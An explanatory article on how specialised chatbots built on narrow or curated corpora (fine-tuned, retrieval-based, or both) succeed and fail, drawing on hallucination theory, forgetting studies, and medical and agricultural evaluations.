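# Reliability of specialised chatbots built on narrow or curated sources

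## What a specialised chatbot is and how its sources shape it

A specialised chatbot is a conversational AI system built or sold for one field, such as medicine or crop advice. Its developer usually starts from an existing large language model and connects it to a corpus, a smaller body of text about the field, such as clinical guidelines or pesticide labels. A chatbot that draws on good documents about wheat may well make fewer mistakes about wheat than one that draws on text from across the internet. Whether it does depends partly on how the developer uses the corpus and on the purposes of the people who chose the documents. It also depends on what "fewer mistakes" means, because some definitions conflict.

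### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it, and repeats the computation until the answer is finished. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (2025) explains that these probabilities are encoded in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers of a large neural network.

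Developers set the weights by pretraining. The network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few makers of a farming or medical chatbot can afford that, so most adapt an existing model, called the base model. A general-purpose model is one trained on very broad text and not adapted to any one field.

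The model does not look up facts in this process. If the training text contained the right spraying interval many times, that interval is the probable continuation and the answer is true. Where the training text was thin or contradictory, the model still produces an equally fluent sentence, but it may be false or have no support in any source. A false or unsupported sentence like this is usually called a hallucination.

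### Four ways of specialising a model

Continued pretraining extends a model's original training with raw text from one field. Its purpose, according to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), is to have the model internalise specialised knowledge. The developers of one medical model, MedFound, used biomedical literature and real clinical data. This training changes the model's weights, but the model doesn't keep the documents themselves. Each journal article slightly shifts a great many weights, and those shifts mix with the shifts from every other article.

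That makes it hard to trace an answer to its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches an open model's complete training data, about 3.2 billion documents, and highlights the parts of an answer that appear there word for word, all within about four and a half seconds. The tool needs all of the training data, which companies often don't release. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The developer has to retrain such a model to update it.

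Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it uses example questions paired with the answers the developer wants. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Forte et al., 2026) shows how little effort this can take. Two experts wrote 600 question-and-answer pairs about recovery after surgery. The team trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 450 of them and used the other 150 to decide when to stop. They froze the original weights and trained small modules inserted into the model. Twenty passes over the 450 examples took 30 to 45 minutes. A fine-tuned model picks up the tone and format of its examples along with some of their content. It keeps no record of which pair an answer came from, and a change in medical guidance requires new pairs and another round of training. The method works the same way whatever the examples contain.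 The makers of Neo-LLM, for example, tuned their model on alternative-health writing.

A tuned model's performance can also depend heavily on the question's format. In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) fine-tuned two of Meta's Llama models on question-and-answer pairs from the literature on electrocardiograms (ECGs). On expert-checked multiple-choice questions from the same literature, the larger tuned model scored 88.2%, against 81.5% for its base model. On 40 harder questions that a cardiologist wrote in a different format, the tuned models did slightly worse than their base models.

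Retrieval leaves the weights alone. For each question, software searches a document collection and pastes the best passages into the model's input, and the model composes its answer from the question and the passages together. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG; OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, works like this. Forte and colleagues built their version on about 360 pages of patient-education material. They cut the pages into overlapping chunks of at most 2,048 tokens and converted each chunk into a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, so that software could compare it with the question. Each chunk then received a score:

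score = 0.4 × similarity of meaning + 0.6 × overlap of words

The model received the twenty best chunks. With ten, the search occasionally missed the relevant discharge instructions, and with thirty, the passages were sometimes redundant or contradictory.

A user of a retrieval system can trace an answer at least to the passages the model was given, and a developer can update the system by swapping a file. Whether retrieval also gives better answers than fine-tuning is less clear. In the surgical comparison, the fine-tuned model got 109 of 120 questions right, the retrieval system 110, and a combination of the two 116, but the differences were not statistically significant. Retrieval fared better on the cardiologist's 40 hard questions, where the smaller Llama model did better with it than without it.

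Standing instructions, technically called a system prompt, are text that the developer places ahead of every conversation, such as an order to answer only questions about surgery. They alter neither the weights nor the documents, and a developer can rewrite them in a minute. They mostly contain rules of conduct, so they do not help a user trace a fact. Their effect can be large, though, and is easily mistaken for an effect of the corpus. Forte and colleagues put 30 questions unrelated to surgery to each of their systems. The fine-tuned model declined all 30 and the retrieval system 27, while the unmodified Gemini declined none. But only the adapted systems had instructions to decline, and the data that the team used to choose settings already contained those 30 questions, so the results do not show that the surgical text caused the gap.

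### One question in two systems

A farmer with young wheat might ask when he can spray dicamba, a common weedkiller. Kansas State University Agronomy's *Spring herbicide decisions on wheat* gives the window as the two-leaf stage until jointing, when the stem begins to lengthen. Spraying dicamba after jointing makes the wheat grow flat along the ground and puts the yield at risk. Similar products have different windows. 2,4-D can be sprayed after the wheat has put out its side shoots (the full-tiller stage) and before the boot stage, when the head swells inside the sheath of the top leaf. MCPA can generally be sprayed from the three-leaf stage until boot.

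Bayer, which sells crop chemicals, has a fine-tuned system for questions like this. According to Microsoft's *Bayer brings agronomic expertise to the edge with Azure AI Foundry* (2025), Bayer took a small Microsoft model and tuned it on its own product labels, regulatory rules and question-and-answer pairs by its experts. The weights of any such model have to hold a great many intervals, in nearly the same words, for products with similar uses. The natural slip is a swap. If the answer for dicamba carries the window for 2,4-D, the farmer may spray after jointing. If the answer for 2,4-D carries the window for dicamba, he may spray at two leaves, which hinders the side shoots and can cost him a good part of the yield. Either answer would read just like a label. (The swap illustrates the mechanism; it is not a recorded failure of Bayer's product.)

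Microsoft also reports that every response comes with a link to its source, and that Bayer can add label changes without retraining from scratch. Fine-tuned weights cannot supply a link by themselves, so the system presumably also looks up sources. Adding changes "without retraining from scratch" could still involve another round of fine-tuning. The account is a customer story and gives no error rates.

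CropWizard, a chatbot from the University of Illinois, uses retrieval. According to CropWizard's *Ag Advisory*, it searches more than 650,000 research papers, farm bulletins and other technical documents and lists the ones it used. *AI Analysis of SDS's & Product Labels* (2025) describes a retrieval chatbot that a team at Purdue's Data Mine built for pesticide labels and safety data sheets.

In a system like that, the answer about wheat can go wrong before the model writes anything. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) points out that earlier studies of retrieval errors tended to overlook this stage because they tested bare-bones systems. A search for dicamba and young crops may return pages about soybeans. It may also find the right page but return only the chunk with the application window, because the chunk with the warning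 about damage didn't rank in the top twenty. Even with the right passage in its input, the model may answer from its weights instead, which goes unnoticed when that answer happens to be right. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes 8.1% of retrieval system failures to models answering from their weights in this way, in a classification based on more than 150 papers.

Both designs can give wrong answers when their sources go out of date, as the case of the herbicide dicamba shows. In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona threw out the labels that had let American farmers spray it over growing soybeans and cotton bred to tolerate it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved new labels on 6 February 2026 (Southern Ag Today, *OTT Dicamba Returns, Prompting Lawsuits*, 2026). The new registration lasts only two growing seasons and cuts the yearly limit from 2.0 pounds per acre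 to 1.0 (EPA, 2026). A model tuned on the 2023 labels would therefore give twice the legal amount, and one tuned in 2025 would rule out a use that is now legal. With retrieval, the developer can add the new label the day it appears, but somebody must also remove the old one, or the search may well return both because their wording is so similar. *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes 7.4% of failures to outdated documents and another 7.8% to documents that contradict each other.

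### Narrow, curated and slanted

A corpus can be narrow, curated, slanted or any combination of these, though people often use the words as if one implied another. A narrow corpus covers one subject, whatever its quality. A curated corpus contains documents that someone selected or checked. A slanted corpus favours a viewpoint or product through its choice of documents or their wording, even if every sentence in it is true. An encyclopedia, for example, would be broad but slanted if one political party appointed all its editors.

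Forte and colleagues curated a narrow surgical collection. Their stated standard was to include current guidance from reputable academic or professional organisations and exclude material that departs from guidelines. AIFARMS's *CropWizard growing from Illinois Chat to cultivate AI for agriculture* (2025) also describes CropWizard's documents as curated. At the time, there were over 200,000 publications, mainly from Extension, the advisory service that American public universities run for farmers. Selecting documents by source is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't show whether anyone has removed bulletins that a newer label has superseded.

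Selecting sources by publisher does not keep out slant either. In its announcement of the new dicamba rules, the EPA praises its own "gold-standard science" and presents the restrictions as the strongest in its history. The University of Nebraska's Extension site for crop advice published the text under the agency's name, so a rule that accepts everything on Extension sites would accept this announcement. The training text of general-purpose models is also curated in a loose sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers filter out duplicates and harmful content. A buyer therefore learns very little from the word "curated" without knowing who selected the sources and what they excluded.

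Slant can also depend on the question. A manufacturer's label is about the best source on how much of a product a user may apply, but a collection of one manufacturer's labels biases the answer on which product to use, even if every label is accurate, because it omits rival products. For example, K-State Agronomy prefers products with fluroxypyr to dicamba against kochia, a common weed, once the wheat is jointing. A collection of only dicamba labels would not include that advice.

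### The parts of reliability

A chatbot's answer is correct if what it states is true, but every sentence can be true and the answer can still leave out what the user needed. This is the difference between errors of commission (stating something false or recommending something harmful) and errors of omission (such as leaving out a test, warning or referral).

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They took 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, altered the details to protect the patients, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. If an action rates 7 or more and the system leaves it out, that is an omission; if it rates 3 or less and the system recommends it, that is a commission. The distance from the middle gives the severity, so that 1 and 9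 are severe, 2 and 8 moderate, 3 and 7 mild. For a simple urinary infection, a missing antibiotic would be an omission and an opioid for the pain a commission. Errors of commission lower the precision *P*, the share of the recommended actions that were appropriate. Omissions lower the recall *R*, the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended. With both weighted by severity, the overall score is

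F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across 20 language models and four clinical retrieval tools. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

The severity of errors needs to be considered separately because a count of errors doesn't show it. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) gives the example of the insecticide imidacloprid, whose correct dose is 0.5 ml per litre of water. An answer of 5 ml is off by one decimal place and can poison the crop and contaminate the surrounding land.

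A system can do well on one of these parts and badly on another. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six general-purpose models on clinical answers for harm from bad advice (commission) and harm from missing advice (omission). Higher scores mean more harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission, against 0.61 for Mistral Large, but 1.13 for omission, against Mistral's 0.86.

Abstention means declining to answer, or stating that the sources do not cover the question. It matters especially with a narrow corpus because more questions fall outside it. RootSource, which draws on Extension publications, promises in *API & embeddable widget* that its model will say plainly when nothing in the collection answers a question. Correctness scores do not show whether a chatbot abstains when it should. In the surgical comparison, the unmodified Gemini correctly answered 102 of the 120 questions inside the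 field but declined none of the 30 outside it. Abstaining also carries risk. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing at all carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases.

Reliability also depends on how well a chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy. If a system attaches 80% confidence to a set of answers, about 80% of them should be right. Most chatbots give no such figure, so users have to go by the tone, which is much the same whether an answer is true or false. Wu and colleagues hold that models cannot reliably signal the limits of their knowledge.

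An answer's fidelity to its cited source is also separate from its accuracy. An answer can be wrong because it faithfully follows an outdated label, or right even though the cited page doesn't contain the information. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) therefore has experts score accuracy and consistency with the evidence separately, each from 1 to 5. So far, software is a poor substitute for those experts. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested RAGAS, an automatic scoring tool, on 400 answers that experts had confirmed were unfaithful to their sources, and RAGAS flagged 36.8% of them.

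## What theory predicts about narrow sources

A corpus can help only with the questions it covers. If a farmer asks a chatbot built on wheat bulletins about a sick calf, the search finds nothing useful. The model then either declines to answer or relies on what it learned in training. In the second case, the farmer gets roughly what the base model would have told him, presented as the answer of a specialised product. Errors should therefore be concentrated in questions the corpus does not cover, and the overall error rate should depend on what people ask as well as on the quality of the documents. A developer who writes the test questions from the documents will miss most of these errors.

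Search software usually returns its best-ranked passages even when the best is a poor match, so the model has to detect when the corpus holds no answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) cites 2025 work by Joren and colleagues in which strong models often hallucinated instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which replacing the right passage with an irrelevant one sometimes made models abstain more. An irrelevant passage, such as one about calves in a collection on wheat, may therefore do less harm than one that nearly answers the question.

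### Facts that appear only once

A model can produce false statements even if its training text contains no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical argument for this. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that no one could work out from a rule. It does not apply to systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which follow from rules that a model can learn.

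Suppose that 20% of the training documents each contain an arbitrary fact that no other document repeats. A method that goes back to Alan Turing takes this share as an estimate of how often the next document would contain a fact not yet in the pile. (If a birdwatcher's last hundred sightings include twenty species that he saw only once, he should expect about one in five of his next sightings to be a new species.) A calibrated model, here one whose statements come up about as often as they do in real text, therefore has to give about 20% of its output to new statements. But the training text doesn't reveal which new statements are true, and for a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Nearly all of that 20% will be false. With *n* training documents, the simplest form of the result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

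hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) lists four: each document contains one statement, no document contains a false statement, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The guarantee weakens if unseen facts can differ widely in how often they occur. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in that case the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

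Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". Their proof compares writing with sorting. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and sort it by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors. Then, with *V* for the number of valid statements and δ for miscalibration,

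error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − *V*/*E* − δ

No method can tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones when they are missing from the training text, so a calibrated model must often get them wrong when it writes. For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate is again the share of facts that appear only once in training, minus some corrections. One of these is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and 20% of birthdays appearing only once, the minimum for a calibrated model is about 18%. With 10,000 examples, that correction alone is 0.90, which exceeds the 20% share and leaves no minimum. The theorem therefore gives a useful minimum only for very large training sets and guarantees nothing either way about a corpus of a few thousand bulletins.

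The theory also describes models immediately after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable in general, because a system that answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never hallucinate. That system would be an extremely narrow specialised chatbot. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document in its input, because software that can detect the contradiction can discard the answer. They add that consulting a fact database can help even if every entry came from the training text. On this account, a narrow corpus should help more when a chatbot searches it than when a model is trained on it.

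If a developer trains a model on a narrow corpus, the risk of hallucination should depend on how often the corpus repeats its facts. The spraying window of a common herbicide appears on the label, in bulletins and in textbooks, while the result of one variety trial in one county may appear once. The model is therefore more likely to hallucinate the trial result, even though such local detail may be why the farmer chose a specialised product. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. Repetition can help, since giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases. Removing duplicates to tidy a training corpus might therefore make its facts harder to learn.

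Two later findings limit the argument. Real fields have structure, so some unseen statements are better guesses than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and found that training sets with more one-off facts led to more correct discoveries. By their reasoning, if each guess has an 80% chance of being true, the model makes four discoveries for each hallucination. But even at those odds, a chatbot should not guess a pesticide's legal dose.

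Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that most factual errors by leading models are failures to recall facts that their weights encode. The models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they first worked through the question in writing. More training text on such facts may therefore not help.

### Tests that reward guessing

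Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a test deducted *L* points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search fails.

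The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this on 4,326 factual questions and four leading models from 2025. As a remedy for hallucination, each model answered twice and abstained if it then judged the two answers inconsistent. The remedy cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%. But when each error was penalised by one point, the remedy raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.28. A team that selects by accuracy would have rejected the remedy. The makers of a narrow chatbot are also tempted to reject such remedies, probably more strongly, because their users will ask many questions that the corpus doesn't cover.

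### Learning new facts and losing old ones

A developer who fine-tunes a model on a narrow corpus often wants to put new facts into it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens to the old ones. They first sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. A fact counted as unknown if the model never produced the right answer, whichever of ten sets of worked examples preceded the question. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and measured it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it did learn them its accuracy elsewhere fell. The team summarised the relation as

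accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

where *K* and *U* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. The worst case was a training set made entirely of unknown facts. After 50 passes over it, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions that it had reliably got right before. When the team stopped training early, at the point of best performance on separate questions, it still answered 95.6%. But early stopping works largely because the model has not yet learned most of the new facts, which is little use to a developer who wanted them in the weights.

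Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on small open models and looked for the cause. Accuracy on old facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as the models trained on new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

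They then taught a model facts about invented places. Some had plausible names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning about ten thousand places with plausible names lowered accuracy on old facts by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for ten thousand places with codes. With a million places, accuracy fell by 39 points for the names and at most four for the codes. The codes should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount if the model had run out of capacity or had merely learned to answer every question.

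New facts therefore seem to overwrite old ones that have similar representations inside the model. A narrow corpus contains many such facts, for example the spraying windows for dicamba and 2,4-D. These experiments didn't test herbicides, so this is an extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account also predicts less forgetting where the old answer scored well above the alternatives and where the model's internal representations have more dimensions. Their models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may forget less.

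A developer can avoid much of the loss. In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the lightly tuned model serves as a reference, and training penalises the new version when its output probabilities drift from the copy's. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones. Training only small added modules, much as the surgical team did with Gemini, worked far less well than self-distillation, which shows that freezing the original weights isn't enough by itself to preserve the original answers.

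Theory predicts less about the loss of general abilities, such as following an argument or declining a question. A model tuned on question-and-answer pairs sees no examples of abstaining if every question has an answer, so it could well abstain less, but the place-name experiments didn't measure that. Some evidence suggests that specialised training can hurt reasoning. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, found that models trained to copy the written reasoning of stronger models scored lower on medical exam questions. Narrow training data can also change a model's whole outlook, which is a different effect from forgetting.

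### When a passage contradicts the model's memory

Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so it causes no forgetting. But a retrieved passage may contradict what the model learned in training, and then the answer can follow only one of them. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured which one models follow, using 1,294 questions in six areas. Of these, 249 were about drug doses and came from UpToDate, a reference site for doctors. Each model answered first without a source, then with a page containing the answer, and then with versions of the page in which the researchers had altered the answer. For drug doses, they multiplied the correct figure by factors from 0.1 to 10.

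One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The correct answer is 30 mg, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. When given the correct page, it answered 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when given a page with that figure, but returned to 20 mg when the page listed 300 mg.

When GPT-4o's memory was right and the page it was given was wrong, it followed the page 60.8% of the time and kept its own answer 32.7% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus followed the page in 31.3% of such cases and kept its own answer in 58.5%. When the page was right and the memory wrong, both models followed the page about 90% of the time. Both models date from 2024, but newer ones have the weakness too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for its own knowledge,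 but only 33.7% when the input contained a plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

*ClashEval* found that models followed a page less often the further its figure was from their own answer, and more often when they had given that answer a low probability. A general-purpose model is likely to give its own answers lower probabilities in a specialised field, so it should follow the corpus more often there. The developer wants this when the corpus is right, but when it is wrong, the model would probably reject absurd errors and repeat plausible ones. The old dicamba label, for example, allows twice the current yearly amount, which is not an absurd figure, and a slanted recommendation may not contain any odd-looking numbers.

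Researchers disagree about how far models defer to the passages they are given. *Three Regimes* compares a study by Longpre and colleagues (2021), in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time, with one by Xie and colleagues (2024), in which they followed the passage 96% of the time. It attributes the gap to the quality of the false evidence. The earlier team swapped names in a text, while the later one used fluent, coherent passages. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), passages changed models' answers least on facts that vary over time or that people dispute. Legal limits are facts of this kind, so a chatbot given the new label to keep it current might still answer with the old limit.

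A passage can also mislead a model without contradicting anything. Vishwanath and colleagues inserted irrelevant remarks into medical exam questions. In one, a boy with painful urination and red urine "joked" that a mystery novel's plot was as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated this as a hint and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, although it noted that this type does not typically cause urinary infections. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 17.9%.

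The team then removed the remarks and added passages from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. Accuracy changed by −10.3% to +1.9%, and most models did worse with the textbook. How closely a passage matched the question made no significant difference. All the questions were multiple-choice, and strong models already do well on them from memory, so the textbook had little to add. It would help more on questions that the models cannot answer alone.

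### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these mechanisms combine in a retrieval system. Let *c* be the chance that the corpus holds the answer, *r* the chance that the search finds it, and *f* the chance that the model reads it correctly. If the search doesn't find the answer, the model abstains with probability *a*. Otherwise it answers from memory, and *m* is the chance that this answer is right. Then

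P(correct) = *c*·*r*·*f* + (1 − *c*·*r*)(1 − *a*)*m*

The first term covers answers from the corpus and the second covers answers from memory. This example uses the invented values *c* = *r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.95, *a* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.6. The search finds the answer for 81% of questions, and the model reads it correctly for 76.95% of all questions. When the search doesn't find the answer, which happens for the other 19%, the model withholds an answer half the time and gets 60% of the other half right, which adds 5.7 percentage points. The other rows of the table each change one thing.

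| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 82.65% | 7.85% | 9.5% |
| The model never abstains (*a* = 0) | 88.35% | 11.65% | 0% |
| The corpus covers half the questions (*c* = 0.5) | 59.25% | 13.25% | 27.5% |
| A tenth of the passages found are false | 75.0% | 15.5% | 9.5% |

On an ordinary accuracy test, the system that never abstains scores 5.7 points higher, although it gives almost 50% more wrong answers. With *m* at 0.6, guessing is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer that leads to a tenfold overdose of an insecticide surely does more harm than that.

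The third row could describe the same product with the same documents after its users start asking broader questions. Forgetting would also hurt this system more. If fine-tuning had cut *m* from 0.6 to 0.45, correct answers would fall by 1.4 points in the system with the starting values and by 4.1 points in the one with half the coverage.

False passages nearly double the errors, and the added errors come with a citation, so a user who follows the link will find the same false statement in the source. The last row assumes that the model follows every false passage it reads. If it kept correct answers from memory as often as GPT-4o did in *ClashEval*, it would recover about 1.6 of the 7.7 points lost. At Claude Opus's rate, it would recover about 2.8.

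Theory can't supply the values for a real product, and the values depend on one another. For instance, an irrelevant passage can lower *m*, because the model may do worse with it than it would from memory alone. Adding the corpus can also either raise or lower overall accuracy. If the model never abstains, accuracy rises only when *f*, multiplied by the share of passages that are true, exceeds *m*. With a tenth of the passages false, that product is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. With this corpus, the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time from memory would rise to 80.7%, while that of a model that is right 90% of the time would fall to 86.4%.

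## Experiments that add medical text to a general model

Researchers can measure what a corpus adds by training a copy of a base model on it and giving both versions the same questions. If nothing else differs, any gap in the scores comes from the added text. Many such pairs exist in medicine, because a medical version usually appears soon after a strong open model is released.

Training on biomedical text helped early language models. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) describes small models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, which did well on biomedical tasks for their size after this training. General-purpose models then grew larger, and ChatGPT-3.5 scored at or near the pass mark on questions from the United States medical licensing exam without specialised training. Developers kept making medical versions of the newer models and typically reported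 that these outperformed the originals.

### Medical models against their own base models

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) checked those reports in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing seven medical models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to the general models they came from. Meditron, for example, is Meta's Llama 2 after continued pretraining on clinical guidelines and articles from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. They tested the models on 13 collections of questions, mostly exams, all with fixed answer options.

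A model's score can shift with the layout of a question, even with a change of punctuation, and the best layout for one model is rarely the best for another. The team therefore chose a layout for each model separately. They sampled ten at random, added a standard one, and drew ten sets of three worked examples to place before the question. That made 110 combinations. They tried these on up to 500 practice questions, and each model then took the real test with its own best combination. (Where a developer had prescribed a layout, they kept it and varied only the examples.)

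To account for chance, the researchers redrew each test's questions 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recomputed the difference in accuracy between the two models each time. They counted a win or loss for the medical model only if the middle 95% of those differences lay entirely above or entirely below zero.

By this standard, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral consistently beat its base model, and both models scored fairly low.

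Exams differ from a doctor's daily work, so Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, added questions about clinical notes, such as what an abbreviation stands for in a particular note. They also raised the number of medical models to ten. With three worked examples, the medical models won 8 of the comparisons on notes (26.7%), tied 5 (16.7%) and lost 17 (56.7%). There were only 30 comparisons (ten models on three collections) because the notes in the other collections were too long to leave room for examples.

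A loss didn't always mean that a model knew less medicine. Replies had to match one answer option exactly, and ambiguous ones counted as wrong. When the team forced every model to pick an answer letter, the share of losses fell from 38.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions and from 56.7% to 43.3% on the notes. Much of the deficit on the exams therefore came from not answering in the required form. But the share of wins on the exams hardly changed, so forcing a choice did not reveal an advantage there.

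Some of the wins had a similar cause. Clinical-Camel was built on a version of Llama 2 that Meta had not trained to follow instructions, and its added data included conversations. Without worked examples, it beat its base model on seven of the eight collections of notes and tied on the other. On three of those collections, the team also supplied examples, which show any model how to reply. With them, Clinical-Camel beat the base model on none of the three and did worse on two. It had apparently learned how to answer a question, but the base model could learn that from three examples. Med42-v1 has the same base model and similar data, and it kept its lead on two of the three collections when given examples, so the form of the answers can't explain every win.

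The medical text did help somewhat on exam-style questions when the team also fine-tuned medical models and their base models on practice questions. Four of the 13 exam-style collections had enough practice questions for this. On those four, the medical versions won 53.8% of the comparisons and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 percentage points. Gains tended to be less frequent in medical models built on Llama 3 than in those built on the older Llama 2, as one would expect if stronger base models have less to learn from the same articles. On the notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. All these results concern questions with fixed options, and Jeong and colleagues accept that medical training might help more with open-ended advice.

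### Why earlier papers had found gains

Jeong and colleagues looked at how the developers of nine medical models, including two that also handle images, had measured their gains. Three had not compared their model with its base model, none had tested whether the difference could be due to chance, and none had fully allowed for the effect of layout.

Testing two models with a prompt chosen to suit only one of them can reverse the result. On one set of clinical questions, Clinical-Camel did best when the word "Question" was between asterisks and followed by an equals sign, while its base model did best with hash marks before the word and a colon after it. When each model used its own best layout and examples on the exam questions, Clinical-Camel won none of the comparisons with its base model and lost 36.4%. When both used the layout and examples that suited Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% and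 lost none.

The team then took both shortcuts at once, choosing the layout for the medical model only and counting any difference in accuracy as a win. Although the models were unchanged, the medical models' share of wins without worked examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on the exam questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on the notes. Developers can do this unintentionally, since it is natural to spend weeks finding prompts that suit a new model and then run the old one with the same prompts.

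To explain why the true gain is so small, Jeong and colleagues point out that nearly all of these medical models learned mainly from PubMed, which is often already in the public collections used to pretrain general models. Training on the same articles again may not add much. If this explanation is right, a narrow corpus helps when the base model was not already trained on similar text.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval on one base model

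Besides continued pretraining on research articles, developers can add medical text through fine-tuning or retrieval. The surgical study, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, tested four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 150 questions: 100 routine questions about recovery, 20 emergencies and 30 questions unrelated to surgery. Three clinicians marked the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

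| Version | Clinical questions right (of 120) | Unrelated questions declined (of 30) | Overall score | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 102 | 0 | 68.0% | 562 |
| Fine-tuned | 109 | 30 | 92.7% | 105 |
| Retrieval | 110 | 27 | 91.3% | 113 |
| Both | 116 | 30 | 97.3% | 145 |

The model fine-tuned on surgical text scored 37 points higher overall than the plain model, but 30 of those points came from declining unrelated questions, as its instructions required. On the clinical questions, fine-tuning added seven correct answers and retrieval added eight, and neither gain was statistically significant. Only the combination of the two, which added 14 correct answers, did significantly better than the plain model.

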